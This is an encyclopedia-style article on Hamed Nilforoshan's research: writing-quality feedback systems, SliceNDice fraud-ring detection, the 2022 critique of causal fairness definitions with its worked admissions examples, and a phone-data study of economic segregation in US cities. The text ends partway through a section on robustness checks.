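# Hamed Nilforoshan: career and research in causal inference and algorithmic fairness

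## Education, career and first publications

Hamed Nilforoshan is a computer scientist who works on causal inference, which separates the effects of an action from what merely accompanies it, and on algorithmic fairness, the study of how automated decisions treat different groups. Nilforoshan's best-known paper, a 2022 critique of causal definitions of fairness written with Johann Gaebler, Ravi Shroff and Sharad Goel, won an Outstanding Paper Award at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Two papers from 2023 covered other topics, one in *Nature* on measuring economic segregation from phone location data and one at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS on predicting the effects of treatments that a model had not been trained on.

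### Education and positions

Nilforoshan earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at Columbia University as a John Jay Scholar, according to Knight-Hennessy Scholars' short biography, *Hamed Nilforoshan-Dardashti*. Nilforoshan's doctorate, also in computer science, is at Stanford, with a place in the 2020 cohort of Knight-Hennessy Scholars, a fellowship programme for the university's graduate students. The biography also lists, without dates, research at the Columbia Data Science Institute, the Stanford Network Analysis Project, Snapchat and Airbnb, and a job as a data scientist at Airbnb. Research subjects included education technology, unequal access to food, online crime and racial discrimination in real estate. Nilforoshan's stated aim is to build methods that "quantify, understand, and mitigate structural inequalities".

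Nilforoshan's progress on the doctorate is less clear. Knight-Hennessy Scholars describes him as "pursuing a PhD", but the text is undated and may come from 2020. The dblp publication list *Hamed Nilforoshan*, last updated on 10 June 2024, ends with papers from 2023 and includes no thesis. Neither source names a supervisor or a current employer.

Nilforoshan also co-wrote *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 Stanford report on large, general-purpose AI models. The report has more than one hundred authors, so its positions cannot be attributed to any one of them.

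### Feedback before the text arrives

Nilforoshan's first papers, written at Columbia with Eugene Wu, concern the text that sites such as Amazon and Airbnb collect from their users. These sites usually sort good text from bad after it is submitted, for instance by letting readers vote on whether a review was helpful. In *PreCog* (2017), Nilforoshan, Wang and Wu argued for stepping in earlier, while the writer can still change the draft. *Dialectic*, which Nilforoshan and Wu had posted a few months before with James Sands, Kevin Lin and Rahul Khanna, had already proposed text boxes with automatic feedback. The PreCog team released its library of text measures under the Dialectic name.

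Web forms already apply this idea to simple fields. If a database only accepts ages between 0 and 100, the form shows an error when someone types 200. Free text is harder to check because there is no perfect review to compare a draft with, standards differ from site to site, and a program that recognises a weak draft must still determine what to tell the writer.

PreCog handles this in three steps. It first slides a window along the draft, estimates the mix of topics in each window, and splits the text where that mix shifts. It then predicts the quality of each segment and of the whole draft with a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The model uses 47 features of the text, including length, spelling errors, emotional tone and resemblance to known good and bad examples. Readers' past votes serve as the training labels. The model classified whole Amazon reviews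 with 85% accuracy, compared with 83% for earlier work on the same set-up. It predicted whether an Airbnb host's profile was above or below the median for trustworthiness with 79% accuracy.

Readers vote on whole reviews, not segments, so the team gave each segment the label of the document it came from. They then paid crowd workers to judge 500 Amazon segments directly. The segment model matched the workers' judgments 71.1% of the time, and the document labels matched them only 69.5% of the time. Labels this noisy are a weak basis for advice, and Nilforoshan and colleagues wrote that the method needed more study on other kinds of text.

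The third step, choosing the advice, is the most original. PreCog looks for combinations of changes that would change the model's classification from low to high quality. It scores each combination by the improvement it brings, divided by the size of the change and multiplied by the model's confidence in the new classification. Earlier systems compared each feature with its typical value in good writing and flagged whatever stood out. For a long, angry review about customer service, they would recommend a shorter, calmer version, when the best revision might be calmer but longer, with details about the product added.

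In the paper's two-feature example, a draft can reach a "high quality" verdict by two routes. The first lowers emotion by 20 points, and the second lowers emotion by 15 and adds 10 to the length, for a combined change of √(15² + 10²), or about 18. With full confidence, the routes score 1/20 = 0.05 and 1/18 ≈ 0.055. Each feature's score is the sum of the scores of the routes that use it, so emotion gets about 0.105 and length 0.055, and the writer gets feedback on tone first. Testing every combination of 47 features would require about 140 trillion sets. The team's shortcut, TCruise, follows the paths of the existing trees and tests only the smallest change that would put the draft on each path.

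The trees learned which features are associated with helpful votes, but this does not show that a writer who changes those features will please readers more. Testing that requires an experiment, and Nilforoshan and Wu (2018) reported one in *Leveraging Quality Prediction Models for Automatic Writing Feedback*, at a conference on web and social media.

They recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. 81 workers finished a review of their own laptop, and 91 finished a profile of themselves as an imaginary Airbnb host. They randomly assigned each writer one of four kinds of feedback. The feedback came from either the new method or an older one that flags outlying features, and it covered either the whole document alone or its segments as well. Evaluators who had not helped write the paper then scored every text before and after revision on a scale from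 1 to 7, without knowing which version they were reading.

| Feedback | Mean gain, laptop reviews | Mean gain, host profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Older method, whole document | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| New method, whole document | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| New method, document and segments | 0.55 | 0.65 |

The new method of choosing advice made a statistically significant difference in both settings. Segment-level comments had no significant effect on their own and helped with the laptop reviews only when combined with the new method. Nilforoshan and Wu suspected that the host profiles, which averaged 2.7 segments compared with 4.1 for the laptop reviews, were too short to leave much to comment on.

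The gains are modest, about half a point on a seven-point scale, and each condition had only 21 to 26 writers, none of whom was writing for a real customer. Some writers did not trust comments from a machine. Six complained that they got the same suggestions again after editing their text and asking for new feedback. Still, because writers were assigned at random, the experiment provides stronger evidence for comparing the methods than any accuracy figure for the quality model could.

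### Accounts that share too much

By August 2019 Nilforoshan, still writing from Columbia, had turned to fraud detection. *SliceNDice* (Nilforoshan and Shah, 2019), written with Neil Shah of Snap, the company behind Snapchat, presents a method for finding groups of accounts that share suspiciously many details. For example, a hundred advertisers that all linked to the same website, logged in from the same internet address and opened their accounts on New Year's Day would warrant investigation, even if each looked unremarkable on its own. The method needs no labelled examples of past fraud, which are often missing when a new kind of abuse appears.

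The paper represents the data as a stack of networks over the same accounts, one network per attribute. In the "internet address" network, two accounts are linked if they share an address, and the link has more weight if few other accounts use that address. Common placeholder values get no weight, because two users who both upload a file named "Test" are not much more likely to be connected. Two users who both upload "Cheap-gucci-ad.jpg" may well be connected.

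To rank groups of different sizes and kinds, Nilforoshan and Shah first wrote down five conditions that any score should meet. Other things being equal, a group is more suspicious if

- its members share more;
- it is larger at the same density of sharing;
- sharing of that kind is rarer on the platform as a whole;
- the same amount of sharing is packed into fewer accounts;
- the sharing falls on rare attributes such as internet addresses and less on common ones such as country.

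Several standard measures, including plain link density, fail the third and fifth conditions because they do not account for the background rate of each kind of sharing.

The score they proposed measures how improbable a group would be if links had arisen by chance. Let v be the number of pairs in the group, ρ the average link weight per pair within it, P the same average over the whole platform, and r = ρ/P. For one attribute the paper's formula can be rearranged to

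v × (r − 1 − ln r) + ln ρ,

and the total is the sum over attributes. The bracket is zero when the group shares no more than the platform average and grows as r rises above 1. Ten accounts make 45 pairs, so if they share three times as much as average the main term is about 41. A hundred accounts with the same r make 4,950 pairs and score about 4,460. The chance model behind this treats links as independent, which they are not, since three accounts at one address produce three links at once. The score is better read as a ranking for human reviewers than as a literal probability.

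N accounts form 2^N − 1 possible groups, too many to check. SliceNDice starts from two accounts with a value in common and grows that seed until the group is denser than the background on each of a few chosen attributes. It then alternates between picking the attributes on which the current accounts look most suspicious and adding or dropping one account while keeping those attributes fixed, until the score stops rising. Because each search finds a local peak and may miss a higher one elsewhere, the program runs thousands of searches in parallel from different starting points.

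Shah and Nilforoshan ran it on about 228,000 advertiser organisations that had joined Snapchat between 2016 and 2019, using 12 attributes. They report 89% precision, meaning roughly nine in ten detections were correct, and the detections included real fraud rings. Precision does not measure how much fraud went unflagged. The figure was also higher because the team, on the advice of Snapchat's reviewers, had first removed about 1,700 organisations, mainly advertising agencies and affiliate networks, which share many details for innocent reasons. In simulated attacks, precision and recall (the share of planted accounts that the search recovers) both exceeded 97%.

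### Causes, potential outcomes and counterfactuals

Those agencies are a small example of a general problem. Things can be correlated for many reasons, and correlations alone are not enough to identify the reason. This is tolerable for a fraud detector, because a person reviews the result. It is more serious when the goal is to determine what an action would change, as in the 2023 paper on predicting the effects of treatments.

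Suppose a school gives tutors to some of its pupils, and the tutored pupils then do worse in the exam than the rest. This doesn't show that tutoring does harm, because the school probably gave tutors to the pupils who were struggling. Statisticians define the effect of tutoring using two *potential outcomes* for each pupil: Y(1), the mark the pupil would get with a tutor, and Y(0), the mark without one. The effect on that pupil is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). Here are four invented pupils with both marks shown, though for a real pupil we can only ever see one.

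| Pupil | Y(0), no tutor | Y(1), tutor | Effect | Had a tutor? | Mark on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 45 | 57 | 12 | yes | 57 |
| Ben | 55 | 63 | 8 | yes | 63 |
| Chloe | 78 | 82 | 4 | no | 78 |
| Dan | 82 | 88 | 6 | no | 82 |

Tutoring raises all four pupils' marks, by 7.5 on average. But the school sees only the last two columns, in which tutored pupils average 60 and the others 80. If the school took that gap as the effect of tutoring, it would conclude that tutoring lowers a pupil's mark by 20.

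Adding more pupils would still leave half of the table missing. Tossing a coin to decide who gets a tutor would help, because in a large enough school the two groups would be alike on average in everything else, including how they would have done without a tutor. The difference between their marks would then come close to the true average effect. For this reason, the writers in the 2018 feedback study were assigned at random. When random assignment isn't possible, researchers compare pupils who look alike on paper, such as those with the same marks last year. They then have to assume that nothing they failed to record influenced both who got a tutor and how well the pupils did, which the data alone cannot confirm.

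"Chloe would have scored 82 with a tutor" is a *counterfactual*, a statement about what would have happened had some fact been different. An experiment can estimate the average effect of tutoring across many pupils, but it cannot show what one particular pupil would have scored. Causal definitions of fairness apply counterfactuals to protected attributes, traits such as race or gender on which the law restricts unequal treatment. They compare the decision a person received with the one that person would have received with a different race or gender. A school could have given Chloe a tutor, but no school, employer or court can change a person's race or gender to test what would have happened.

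## The 2022 critique of causal definitions of fairness

By 2022 researchers had proposed many causal definitions of fairness, but few had asked what would happen if an institution enforced one. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) sorted the popular definitions into two families and proved that policies which obey them almost always do worse, on the decision makers' own goals, than some policy that ignores them. The paper won one of the ten Outstanding Paper Awards that ICML gave that year. In a 117-page sequel in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, the group added Sam Corbett-Davies as an author and extended the argument to definitions that do not involve causes (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023).

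### Two families of definitions

The running example is a college that can admit only a share b of its applicants. The admissions committee sees each applicant's features X, a test score and race. Its decision policy d(x) gives every applicant with features x a probability of admission, and D is the resulting decision, 1 for admission and 0 for rejection. Race is the protected attribute A, which takes two values, a0 and a1, with a1 denoting a historically underrepresented group. The potential outcome Y(1) is whether an applicant would earn a degree if admitted, and Y(0) is whether the applicant would earn one, perhaps elsewhere, if rejected.

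One family limits how decisions may affect disparities between groups. Its best-known member, *counterfactual equalized odds*, has the formula

D ⊥ A | Y(1),

which means that admission is independent of race among applicants with the same Y(1). The college must admit the same share of each race among those who would graduate if admitted, and again among those who would not. *Counterfactual predictive parity* concerns the rejected applicants: the share who would have graduated if admitted must be the same for each race. *Conditional principal fairness* requires equal admission rates among applicants who have the same Y(0), the same Y(1) and the same values of some chosen features.

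The other family limits how the protected attribute may affect decisions. Hiding race from the committee is not enough for this, because race can affect schooling, and schooling affects test scores. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a stricter condition, which the 2022 paper writes as

E[D(a′) | X] = E[D | X].

E stands for an average, and D(a′) is the decision an applicant would have received as a member of group a′, with schooling and test score changed to match. In their conference slides, Nilforoshan and colleagues give the example of three majority applicants who scored 95 but might have scored 80, 85 and 90 with the educational opportunities of the minority group. Under *counterfactual fairness*, the college must admit these lower-scoring versions at the same rate as the real applicants.

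*Path-specific fairness* applies the same requirement only to chosen causal paths. A committee might accept an effect of race through academic preparation but object to one through access to test coaching.

### Why efficient policies break the rules

Members of the committee may disagree about the value of diversity. The paper gives each of them a utility of the form

u(x) = E[Y(1) | X = x] + λ · 1[group a1].

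The first term is the applicant's chance of graduating if admitted. The second adds a nonnegative bonus λ if the applicant belongs to a1. At λ = 1/4, belonging to a1 counts as much as an extra 25 percentage points in the chance of graduating. A policy is *strongly Pareto dominated* if there is another policy within the budget that every member strictly prefers, whatever their λ.

These members all rank applicants within a group in the same order. Suppose the college admits someone from a1 with a 50% chance of graduating and rejects someone else from a1 with a 70% chance. Swapping the two adds 0.2 expected graduates without changing the size or racial mix of the class, so everyone on the committee favours the swap. Once no such swaps remain, the policy admits everyone above a cut-off in each group and rejects everyone below it. The cut-offs can differ between groups.

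Theorem 1 shows that fairness constraints almost always exclude policies of this form. With two groups, the college sets two cut-offs. Because it must fill the available places, choosing one cut-off determines the other, and equalizing admission rates among would-be graduates then fixes both. Counterfactual equalized odds also requires equal rates among would-be non-graduates, but the college has no cut-off left to adjust. This last condition might hold by coincidence, but moving a few would-be non-graduates across a cut-off would break it. A similar argument applies to conditional principal fairness and to versions of path-specific fairness that compare applicants within a limited number of broad categories.

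"Almost always" has a precise meaning here. If scores can only be low, medium or high, each possible population, such as 5% low, 5% medium and 90% high, is a point in a triangle. The populations in which the coincidence occurs take up none of the triangle's area, so a point chosen at random has zero probability of being one of them. Describing realistic populations takes infinitely many dimensions, so Nilforoshan and colleagues used the theory of prevalence, which extends the idea of "no area" to infinite-dimensional spaces.

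The theorem does not show how large the loss is. A policy counts as dominated even if the better alternative would produce only one more graduate per million applicants. The theorem also does not fully match the running example. Its proof holds the value of each kind of applicant fixed while the population varies, but a committee that cares about test scores only because they predict graduation would change its valuations as the population changed. Corbett-Davies and colleagues left the general version of that case as an open problem, but they proved the result for counterfactual equalized odds when the predicted graduation chances in each group follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1.

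Nilforoshan and colleagues illustrated the losses by simulating 100,000 applicants, about a third of them in a1, to a college with room for half. Applicants in a1 had fewer educational opportunities on average, which lowered their preparation and their scores. For each of the five definitions, the team computed the permitted policy with the highest utility at λ = 1/4. All five policies were strongly Pareto dominated, meaning that for each one, another policy gave the college both more graduates and more students from a1.

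The best policy permitted under counterfactual fairness, or under path-specific fairness applied to the route from schooling to test score, was a lottery that gave every applicant a 50% chance of admission. The college could do better by keeping the same number of places for each group and giving them to the applicants most likely to graduate. The simulation illustrates the theorem but does not estimate the loss at any real college, because the authors chose its equations themselves.

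Counterfactual predictive parity is a partial exception. It adds only one condition to the budget, and two cut-offs can sometimes satisfy both. Even so, the team proved that it leads to dominated policies if a1 has the lower average graduation rate and the predicted chances in both groups follow beta distributions of a similar shape. This is because rejected applicants from a1 would then tend to have worse prospects than rejected applicants from a0. To even this out, the college has to reject stronger applicants from a1, and so hold the disadvantaged group to a higher standard.

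### How counterfactual fairness becomes a lottery

Theorem 2 gives general conditions under which the lottery is the only option. The example below uses invented numbers to show how this happens. In it, scores are either high or low, and every applicant could have had either score as a member of the other group. The college initially plans to admit all the high scorers in a0 and none of the low scorers.

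| Applicant | Chance of a high score in the other group | Chance of admission under the plan | Average chance in the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| a0, high score | 60% | 100% | 70% |
| a0, low score | 10% | 0% | 45% |
| a1, high score | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| a1, low score | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Counterfactual fairness requires the last two columns to match. A high scorer in a1 would have had a 90% chance of a high score, and therefore of admission, in a0, so the college must admit 90% of these applicants. By the same reasoning, it must admit 40% of the low scorers in a1. The rows for a0 then don't match. High scorers in a0 would have had an average admission chance of 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70% as members of a1, but the plan admits 100% of them.

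Suppose the college changes the a0 figures to 70% and 45%. The a1 figures must then become 67.5% and 55%, which requires 62.5% and 56.25% for a0. The gap between high and low scorers in a0 has shrunk from 100 percentage points to 25 and then to about 6. It disappears only when all four kinds of applicant have the same chance, in this case 60%.

The general proof starts with the applicants who have the highest chance of admission. Their chance must equal an average of the chances of applicants in the other group, and an average can equal the maximum only if every number in it equals the maximum.

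If the committee also knows each applicant's age, and race has no effect on age, the college can admit people by age but still has to ignore their scores. Nilforoshan and colleagues called this "a largely unintended consequence of the mathematical formalism".

The result depends on variation in the counterfactual scores. If belonging to a1 lowered everyone's score by exactly 10 points, the college could admit applicants from a0 who scored above 80 and applicants from a1 who scored above 70. Nobody's decision would then depend on their race. This policy consists of two group cut-offs, so it can be efficient as well as fair. Theorem 1 does not rule it out, because, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues later pointed out, its proof does not cover definitions that compare applicants with identical features. The authors considered such constant shifts unrealistic, since they expected the effect of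 race on scores to vary considerably from person to person.

### Decisions based on inferred traits

The most direct challenge to the lottery result comes from the 2017 paper in which Kusner and colleagues proposed basing predictions on latent traits, background factors that race does not affect. One of their examples is the equation X = αA + e, in which a feature X depends on group membership A and on everything else about the person, e. Anyone who knows α can subtract αA from X to recover e exactly. A college could then admit people according to e, which would be counterfactually fair without being a lottery. Theorem 2 permits this for the same reason it permits admission by age.

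Usually, though, several latent values fit the same record. In the invented example, the trait could be whether an applicant would score high in either group. Among high scorers, 60% in a0 and 90% in a1 have this trait, and no low scorers do. If the college admits high scorers at those rates, as its best estimate of who has the trait, the policy fails the 2022 test. High scorers in a0 have a 60% chance of admission, while their counterparts in a1 would average 0.6 × 90% = 54%, so estimating the trait does not get around the lottery result.

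Kusner and colleagues avoid this by holding the latent value fixed across the real and counterfactual worlds, including any random draw that stands in for it. In the 2022 version, the college applies its policy afresh to the counterfactual record. The two approaches agree if the record reveals the latent value exactly, and otherwise they test different things. The 2022 version seems closer to what a college would do, since the college has only the record.

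Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, worked out the case of exact recovery. They assumed that latent traits are independent of group and that a person's group and features together reveal them. The most accurate fair prediction is then a weighted average of two ordinary predictions, one for the real person and one for the counterfactual version, with weights equal to the groups' shares of the population. With equal groups and predictions of 0.8 and 0.6, both versions get 0.7. The cost in squared error is

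Var(A) × E[(difference between the two predictions)²],

or 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01 in this example. If the counterfactual features are only estimates, perfect fairness is no longer guaranteed, and the possible violation grows with the error in the estimates. Zhou and colleagues tested the method on synthetic and semi-synthetic data, where the true counterfactuals are easier to come by than in a real admissions office. Their work shows that counterfactual fairness need not mean a lottery, provided that someone can work out fairly precisely how each applicant would have done in another group.

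Other critics thought the definition was too weak. *Demographic parity* requires only that the college admit the same share of each group. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that any predictor satisfying demographic parity can be made counterfactually fair by modifying it trivially and choosing a suitable causal model and latent traits. Silva (2024), who co-wrote the 2017 paper, replied in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that a critic can just as easily choose a causal model that fits the same data and makes the predictor unfair.

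The invented example supports Silva on this point. A college that admitted an equal share of each group, all of them high scorers, would satisfy demographic parity but not counterfactual fairness, because some of the low scorers would have scored high had they belonged to the other group. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that counterfactual fairness does imply demographic parity in a model of university admissions without hidden common causes.

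### From admissions to medicine

The 2023 paper repeats the admissions simulation with a million applicants and room for a quarter of them. This time the team mapped all the policies that each definition permits, not just the best one at a single λ, and found that none of them was efficient.

The paper also covers decisions that involve no competition for places, such as diabetes screening, where doctors can test everyone whose risk is high enough to justify a blood test. Using survey data on about 15,000 US adults, Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that a 1.5% risk threshold would mean screening 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of White Americans. Screening 75% of each group would require a threshold of 2.2% for Asian Americans and 1% for White Americans. Members of both groups would be worse off, because doctors would miss some Asian patients at fairly high risk and test some White patients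 for whom the test isn't worthwhile.

Leaving race out of the risk model causes a similar problem. Among people with an estimated risk of 1.5% under a race-blind model, about 3% of Asian patients and 1% of White patients actually had diabetes. The authors still accepted that the legal, political and social benefits of race-blind models may sometimes outweigh this inaccuracy.

Their most detailed case is a hospital programme for patients with complex needs. They used a synthetic dataset that closely mirrors the records of about 49,000 real patients, and assumed the programme had room for 2% of them. If it enrolled the patients most likely to have high medical costs, 758 of those enrolled would turn out to have high costs and 205 would be Black. Equalizing false negative rates, meaning the share of high-cost patients the programme missed in each racial group, reduced these figures to 747 and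 113. Black patients were more likely to have high costs, so the original rule had missed a smaller share of the high-cost patients among them. Equalizing the rates therefore meant setting a higher threshold for enrolling Black patients.

Among women aged 25 to 34, however, Black patients had lower costs, and the same constraint increased the number of Black patients enrolled. So a constraint of this kind can help or harm a disadvantaged group, depending on the population. The original rule was not a good standard of fairness either. Black patients had more chronic conditions than White patients with similar expected costs, a problem Obermeyer and colleagues had identified in 2019. A programme meant for the sickest patients should therefore not select them by cost.

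### Outcomes and procedures

Nilforoshan and colleagues end their slides with a blunter summary than the paper's. They say that causal definitions lead to inefficient decisions, "perversely harming the groups they were designed to protect", and that it may be better to optimize directly for outcomes such as degrees and diversity. "Harm" here means a loss compared with the best available alternative, which may differ from what an institution would otherwise do. In the 2022 simulation, the lottery admits half of group a1, while a college that took the applicants most likely to graduate would admit less than half, because the group's members have lower predicted graduation rates.

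The better alternative may also be illegal, because efficient policies generally set a different cut-off for each race, and in 2023 the US Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions. Corbett-Davies and colleagues noted the ruling and pointed out that colleges can still pursue other kinds of diversity, such as economic or geographic.

A defender of causal fairness can also reject the choice of goals. The utilities in the theorems count graduates and diversity, but leave out the view that treating someone differently because of race is wrong whatever the results. Corbett-Davies and colleagues conceded that people might favour fair procedures on principle, or because such procedures build trust and so improve later outcomes, but replied that no one has clearly set out the ethical basis of many formal definitions. That is a reasonable complaint, but it does not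 settle the matter. The theorems show that enforcing a definition leads to worse outcomes, and someone who values the procedure enough could accept them.

The authors also raised a more basic doubt about the second family of definitions, because it is unclear what changing a person's race would mean. Researchers can sometimes study *perceived* race instead, for instance by changing the name on a job application. The theorems take the counterfactuals as given, so this doubt is a separate reason for caution about the definitions.

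Two later papers on causal fairness, *FairPFN* (2025) and *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), draw on a framework by Drago Plečko and Elias Bareinboim that splits a disparity into direct, indirect and spurious effects of the protected attribute. Neither is a reply to the 2022 paper. The 2022 theorems are no objection to an auditor measuring these effects without forcing any of them to zero. But the 2026 paper also uses a definition under which a predictor is fair only if all three effects are zero, and anyone who enforces it will have to ask what harm it does to the people concerned.

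## Measuring economic segregation from phone location data

A large city could either increase or reduce contact between rich and poor. Many writers on cities have expected it to increase contact, because a varied population shares limited space and public transport. But a large city also has enough people of every kind for residents to seek out others like themselves. Home addresses can't settle the question because they don't show who meets whom. *Mobility patterns are associated with experienced income segregation in large US cities* (Moro, Calacci and colleagues, 2021) used phone data on 4.5 million people to study the places they visited, but it covered 11 large cities and no small ones for comparison.

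Nilforoshan, Looi and colleagues compared US cities of all sizes and found more segregation in the large ones. They published the results in *Nature* in 2023 as *Human mobility networks reveal increased segregation in large cities*. Nilforoshan, then a doctoral student in Jure Leskovec's lab at Stanford, was first author, with Wenli Looi and Emma Pierson as equal contributors. The other authors included the sociologist David Grusky.

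### From phone signals to encounters

SafeGraph, a company that collects location data from smartphone apps, supplied about 62 billion "pings" from 92 million users for March, July and November 2017. A ping records where a phone was at one moment. The median user had 12 pings, and the team dropped everyone with fewer than 500.

To find each remaining person's home, the researchers looked for a spot where the phone stayed still between 6 p.m. and 9 a.m. on at least three dates. They matched that spot to the nearest residential property and looked up its estimated monthly rent on the property website Zillow. They used this rent to measure economic standing for both owners and tenants. After further checks, 9,567,559 people remained.

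Two people counted as crossing paths if their phones sent pings less than 50 metres and five minutes apart. The team chose 50 metres because the old expectation about cities concerns people seeing one another, whether or not they speak. Comparing every pair of pings would have taken about ten years of computing time, so the team used an index that finds nearby points without checking all the pairs. The search took under a week and found 1.57 billion encounters across 382 metropolitan areas and 2,829 counties. Phones sent only about one ping an hour during the day, so many real encounters must be missing.

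### Computing exposure segregation

The team defined the exposure segregation of an area as

Corr(own rent, average rent of the people encountered),

where Corr is the ordinary correlation coefficient. At 0, people's own rent gives no clue to the rents of those they meet. Each person met counts once, however often the two cross paths. Someone who passes a $1,000 tenant twice and a $2,000 tenant once therefore has an average of $1,500, when counting every meeting would give $1,333.

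Here are four invented residents, first in a city with separate venues for rich and poor and then in a town with one diner.

| Resident | Own rent | Average rent of people met, city | Average rent of people met, town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed | $1,000 | $1,450 | $1,650 |
| Fay | $1,500 | $1,850 | $2,050 |
| Gus | $2,000 | $1,650 | $1,450 |
| Hana | $2,500 | $2,050 | $1,850 |

Every column averages $1,750. In the city, Ed is $750 below that average and the people he meets are $300 below it, which gives a product of 225,000. The four products add up to 400,000. The squared distances from the average add up to 1,250,000 in one column and 200,000 in the other. Dividing 400,000 by the square root of 1,250,000 × 200,000 gives a correlation of 0.8. In the town, the products add up to 0, so the correlation is 0.

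The team describes a score of 1 as complete segregation, but the score can be 1 even when people also meet others who are richer or poorer. For example, the correlation would be 1 if every extra $500 in a person's rent went with exactly $10 more in the average rent of the people they met. The score measures how consistently the average rent of the people met rises with a person's own rent, more than how much it rises.

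Sparse data could also have produced the headline result by accident. If the phones record only five of a person's encounters, the average is noisy, and noise pulls a correlation towards zero. Small cities have less data, so they would have looked more integrated than they are. To prevent this, the team fitted a statistical model that separates noise in single encounters from real differences between people. With own rent scaled to have a variance of 1, the corrected score is

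a / √(a² + s²),

where a is the slope relating own rent to the rent of people met, and s² is the variance of people's true averages around that line.

### Large cities and small ones

Exposure segregation was 67% higher (95% confidence interval 49% to 87%) in the ten largest metropolitan areas than in those with fewer than 100,000 residents. The rank correlation between population and segregation was 0.62 across all 382 metropolitan areas, and the correlation across counties was 0.45.

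Population size accounts for only part of the difference in segregation between areas. The supplement to the preprint of the same title (Nilforoshan, Looi and colleagues, 2022) gives a score for each area. Baltimore and Denver each had nearly three million people, but Baltimore scored 0.61 and Denver 0.35, the national median. In the preprint's regressions, an increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of population was associated with a rise of 0.059 in the score. Controlling for rent inequality, residential segregation, racial make-up and several other traits cut that rise by about half, to 0.028.

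Los Angeles and Chicago both scored 0.44, and Dallas scored 0.51. Squaring these scores shows that a resident's own rent accounts for roughly a fifth to a quarter of the variation in the average rent of the people they meet. This is much weaker segregation than Stanford's press release, *Big cities foster socioeconomic segregation. Here’s how we can fix that*, describes. It states that most people in big cities don't interact with anyone outside their own socioeconomic bracket.

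The usual address-based measure, the neighbourhood sorting index, is the same correlation computed as if people met everyone in their home census tract, an area of about 4,000 residents, and nobody else. The median exposure segregation was 38% lower than the median of this index, which suggests that people mix more when they go out than their addresses imply. Only 2.4% of encounters took place with both people in their home tract, and encounters with both people outside it were 50% less segregated. The address-based index also rises with population, with a rank correlation of 0.52 in the preprint. The phone data are therefore consistent with the older picture of large cities as more segregated, and they show that daily movement does not cancel the difference.

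### Specialised venues and shared hubs

Nilforoshan and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater choice of venues in large areas. In a place with one diner, Leskovec said in the press release, "everyone goes there, rich or poor". The average resident of one of the ten largest areas had 22 times as many restaurants within 10 kilometres of home as the average resident of a small one. Restaurants in the largest areas also varied more in the median rent of their visitors, with a relative spread 63% greater. Exposure segregation inside restaurants was 29% higher there.

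Types of venue follow a similar pattern. Places of worship are numerous and close to home, and they were 75% more segregated than stadiums, which draw visitors from a whole city. Golf courses are an exception, since they are few but highly segregated. This is because their prices differ widely. Around Miami, the minimum cost of playing was $17 at one club and $199,200 at another.

Two simulations in the preprint tested rival explanations. In the first, people in every city had the same preference for meeting others of similar economic standing, and larger cities were less segregated because they contain a wider range of people. The second kept each person's mix of activities but shuffled people among venues of the same type, so that restaurant-goers met at random restaurants. Segregation nearly vanished in cities of every size. Which restaurant people choose therefore affects segregation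 much more than whether they go to a restaurant or a golf course.

The team then looked for something planners could change. More than half of all encounters (56.9%) took place within a kilometre of a shopping centre, plaza or similar hub, on 2.5% of the land. Their *bridging index* asks how varied people's company would be if everyone used only the hub nearest home:

Σ nᵢGᵢ / (N × G).

Here nᵢ is the number of people whose nearest hub is hub i, and Gᵢ is the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, of their rents. N is the number of people in the whole area, and G is the Gini index of their rents. If a city has a rich half and a poor half, with a mall at the centre of each, each mall serves people with similar rents and the index is low. If the malls are instead at the two ends of the boundary between the halves, both serve a mixture and the index approaches 1.

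The index had a rank correlation of −0.78 with exposure segregation. The ten areas with the highest values were 53% less segregated than the ten with the lowest. The team's main example is Fayetteville, North Carolina, whose malls are within reach of both rich and poor districts. Montgomery, Alabama, has a similar population and level of inequality, but its hubs serve separate groups, and it was 74% more segregated than Fayetteville.

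These figures overstate the effect of hub placement, because the index also rises when housing is more mixed or when there are fewer hubs. To measure how much, Nilforoshan and colleagues kept each city's homes and number of hubs but placed the hubs at random. The randomised index still accounted for 52% of the variation in the segregation rankings, compared with 60% for the index based on actual locations, a statistically significant but modest difference.

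The size gap, the spread of restaurant customers and the correlation with the bridging index are descriptive findings. The claims that specialised venues cause the segregation and that moving hubs would reduce it are causal, and the study has no experiment or before-and-after comparison to support them. Nobody observed the potential outcome that matters for planning, such as how segregated Montgomery would be with its malls somewhere else. Developers choose sites for reasons that may also affect mixing, including roads, land prices and local incomes, and the team's regressions did not control for all of these.

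The preprint's abstract reports "evidence" that large cities offer more differentiated spaces, while the later *Nature* abstract says more firmly that the segregation "arises because" they do. Stanford's website for the project, *Exposure Segregation*, recommends zoning laws that encourage developers to build hubs between diverse neighbourhoods. The body of the *Nature* paper says only that such laws "may" reduce segregation, which fits the evidence better.

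### Samples, strangers and privacy

The final sample contains about a tenth of the original users and overrepresents people whose phones report often and who sleep in one place. The team acknowledged that homeless people are poorly represented. In response to concerns about bias, they cited two earlier sources, one published by SafeGraph itself, that found SafeGraph's data well balanced by race, income and education. They also confirmed that the census profile of the sample's home areas resembled that of the country, but this doesn't show that the phone users within each neighbourhood are typical of it. The main findings held when they replaced rent with local household income or education.

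A second objection is that two phones 50 metres apart may belong to drivers who never notice each other. The preprint reports results under stricter definitions.

| Encounters counted | Share of pairs kept | Median segregation | Rank correlation with main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.35 | – |
| None on roads | 39% | 0.37 | 0.98 |
| Both people stationary | 5% | 0.44 | 0.87 |
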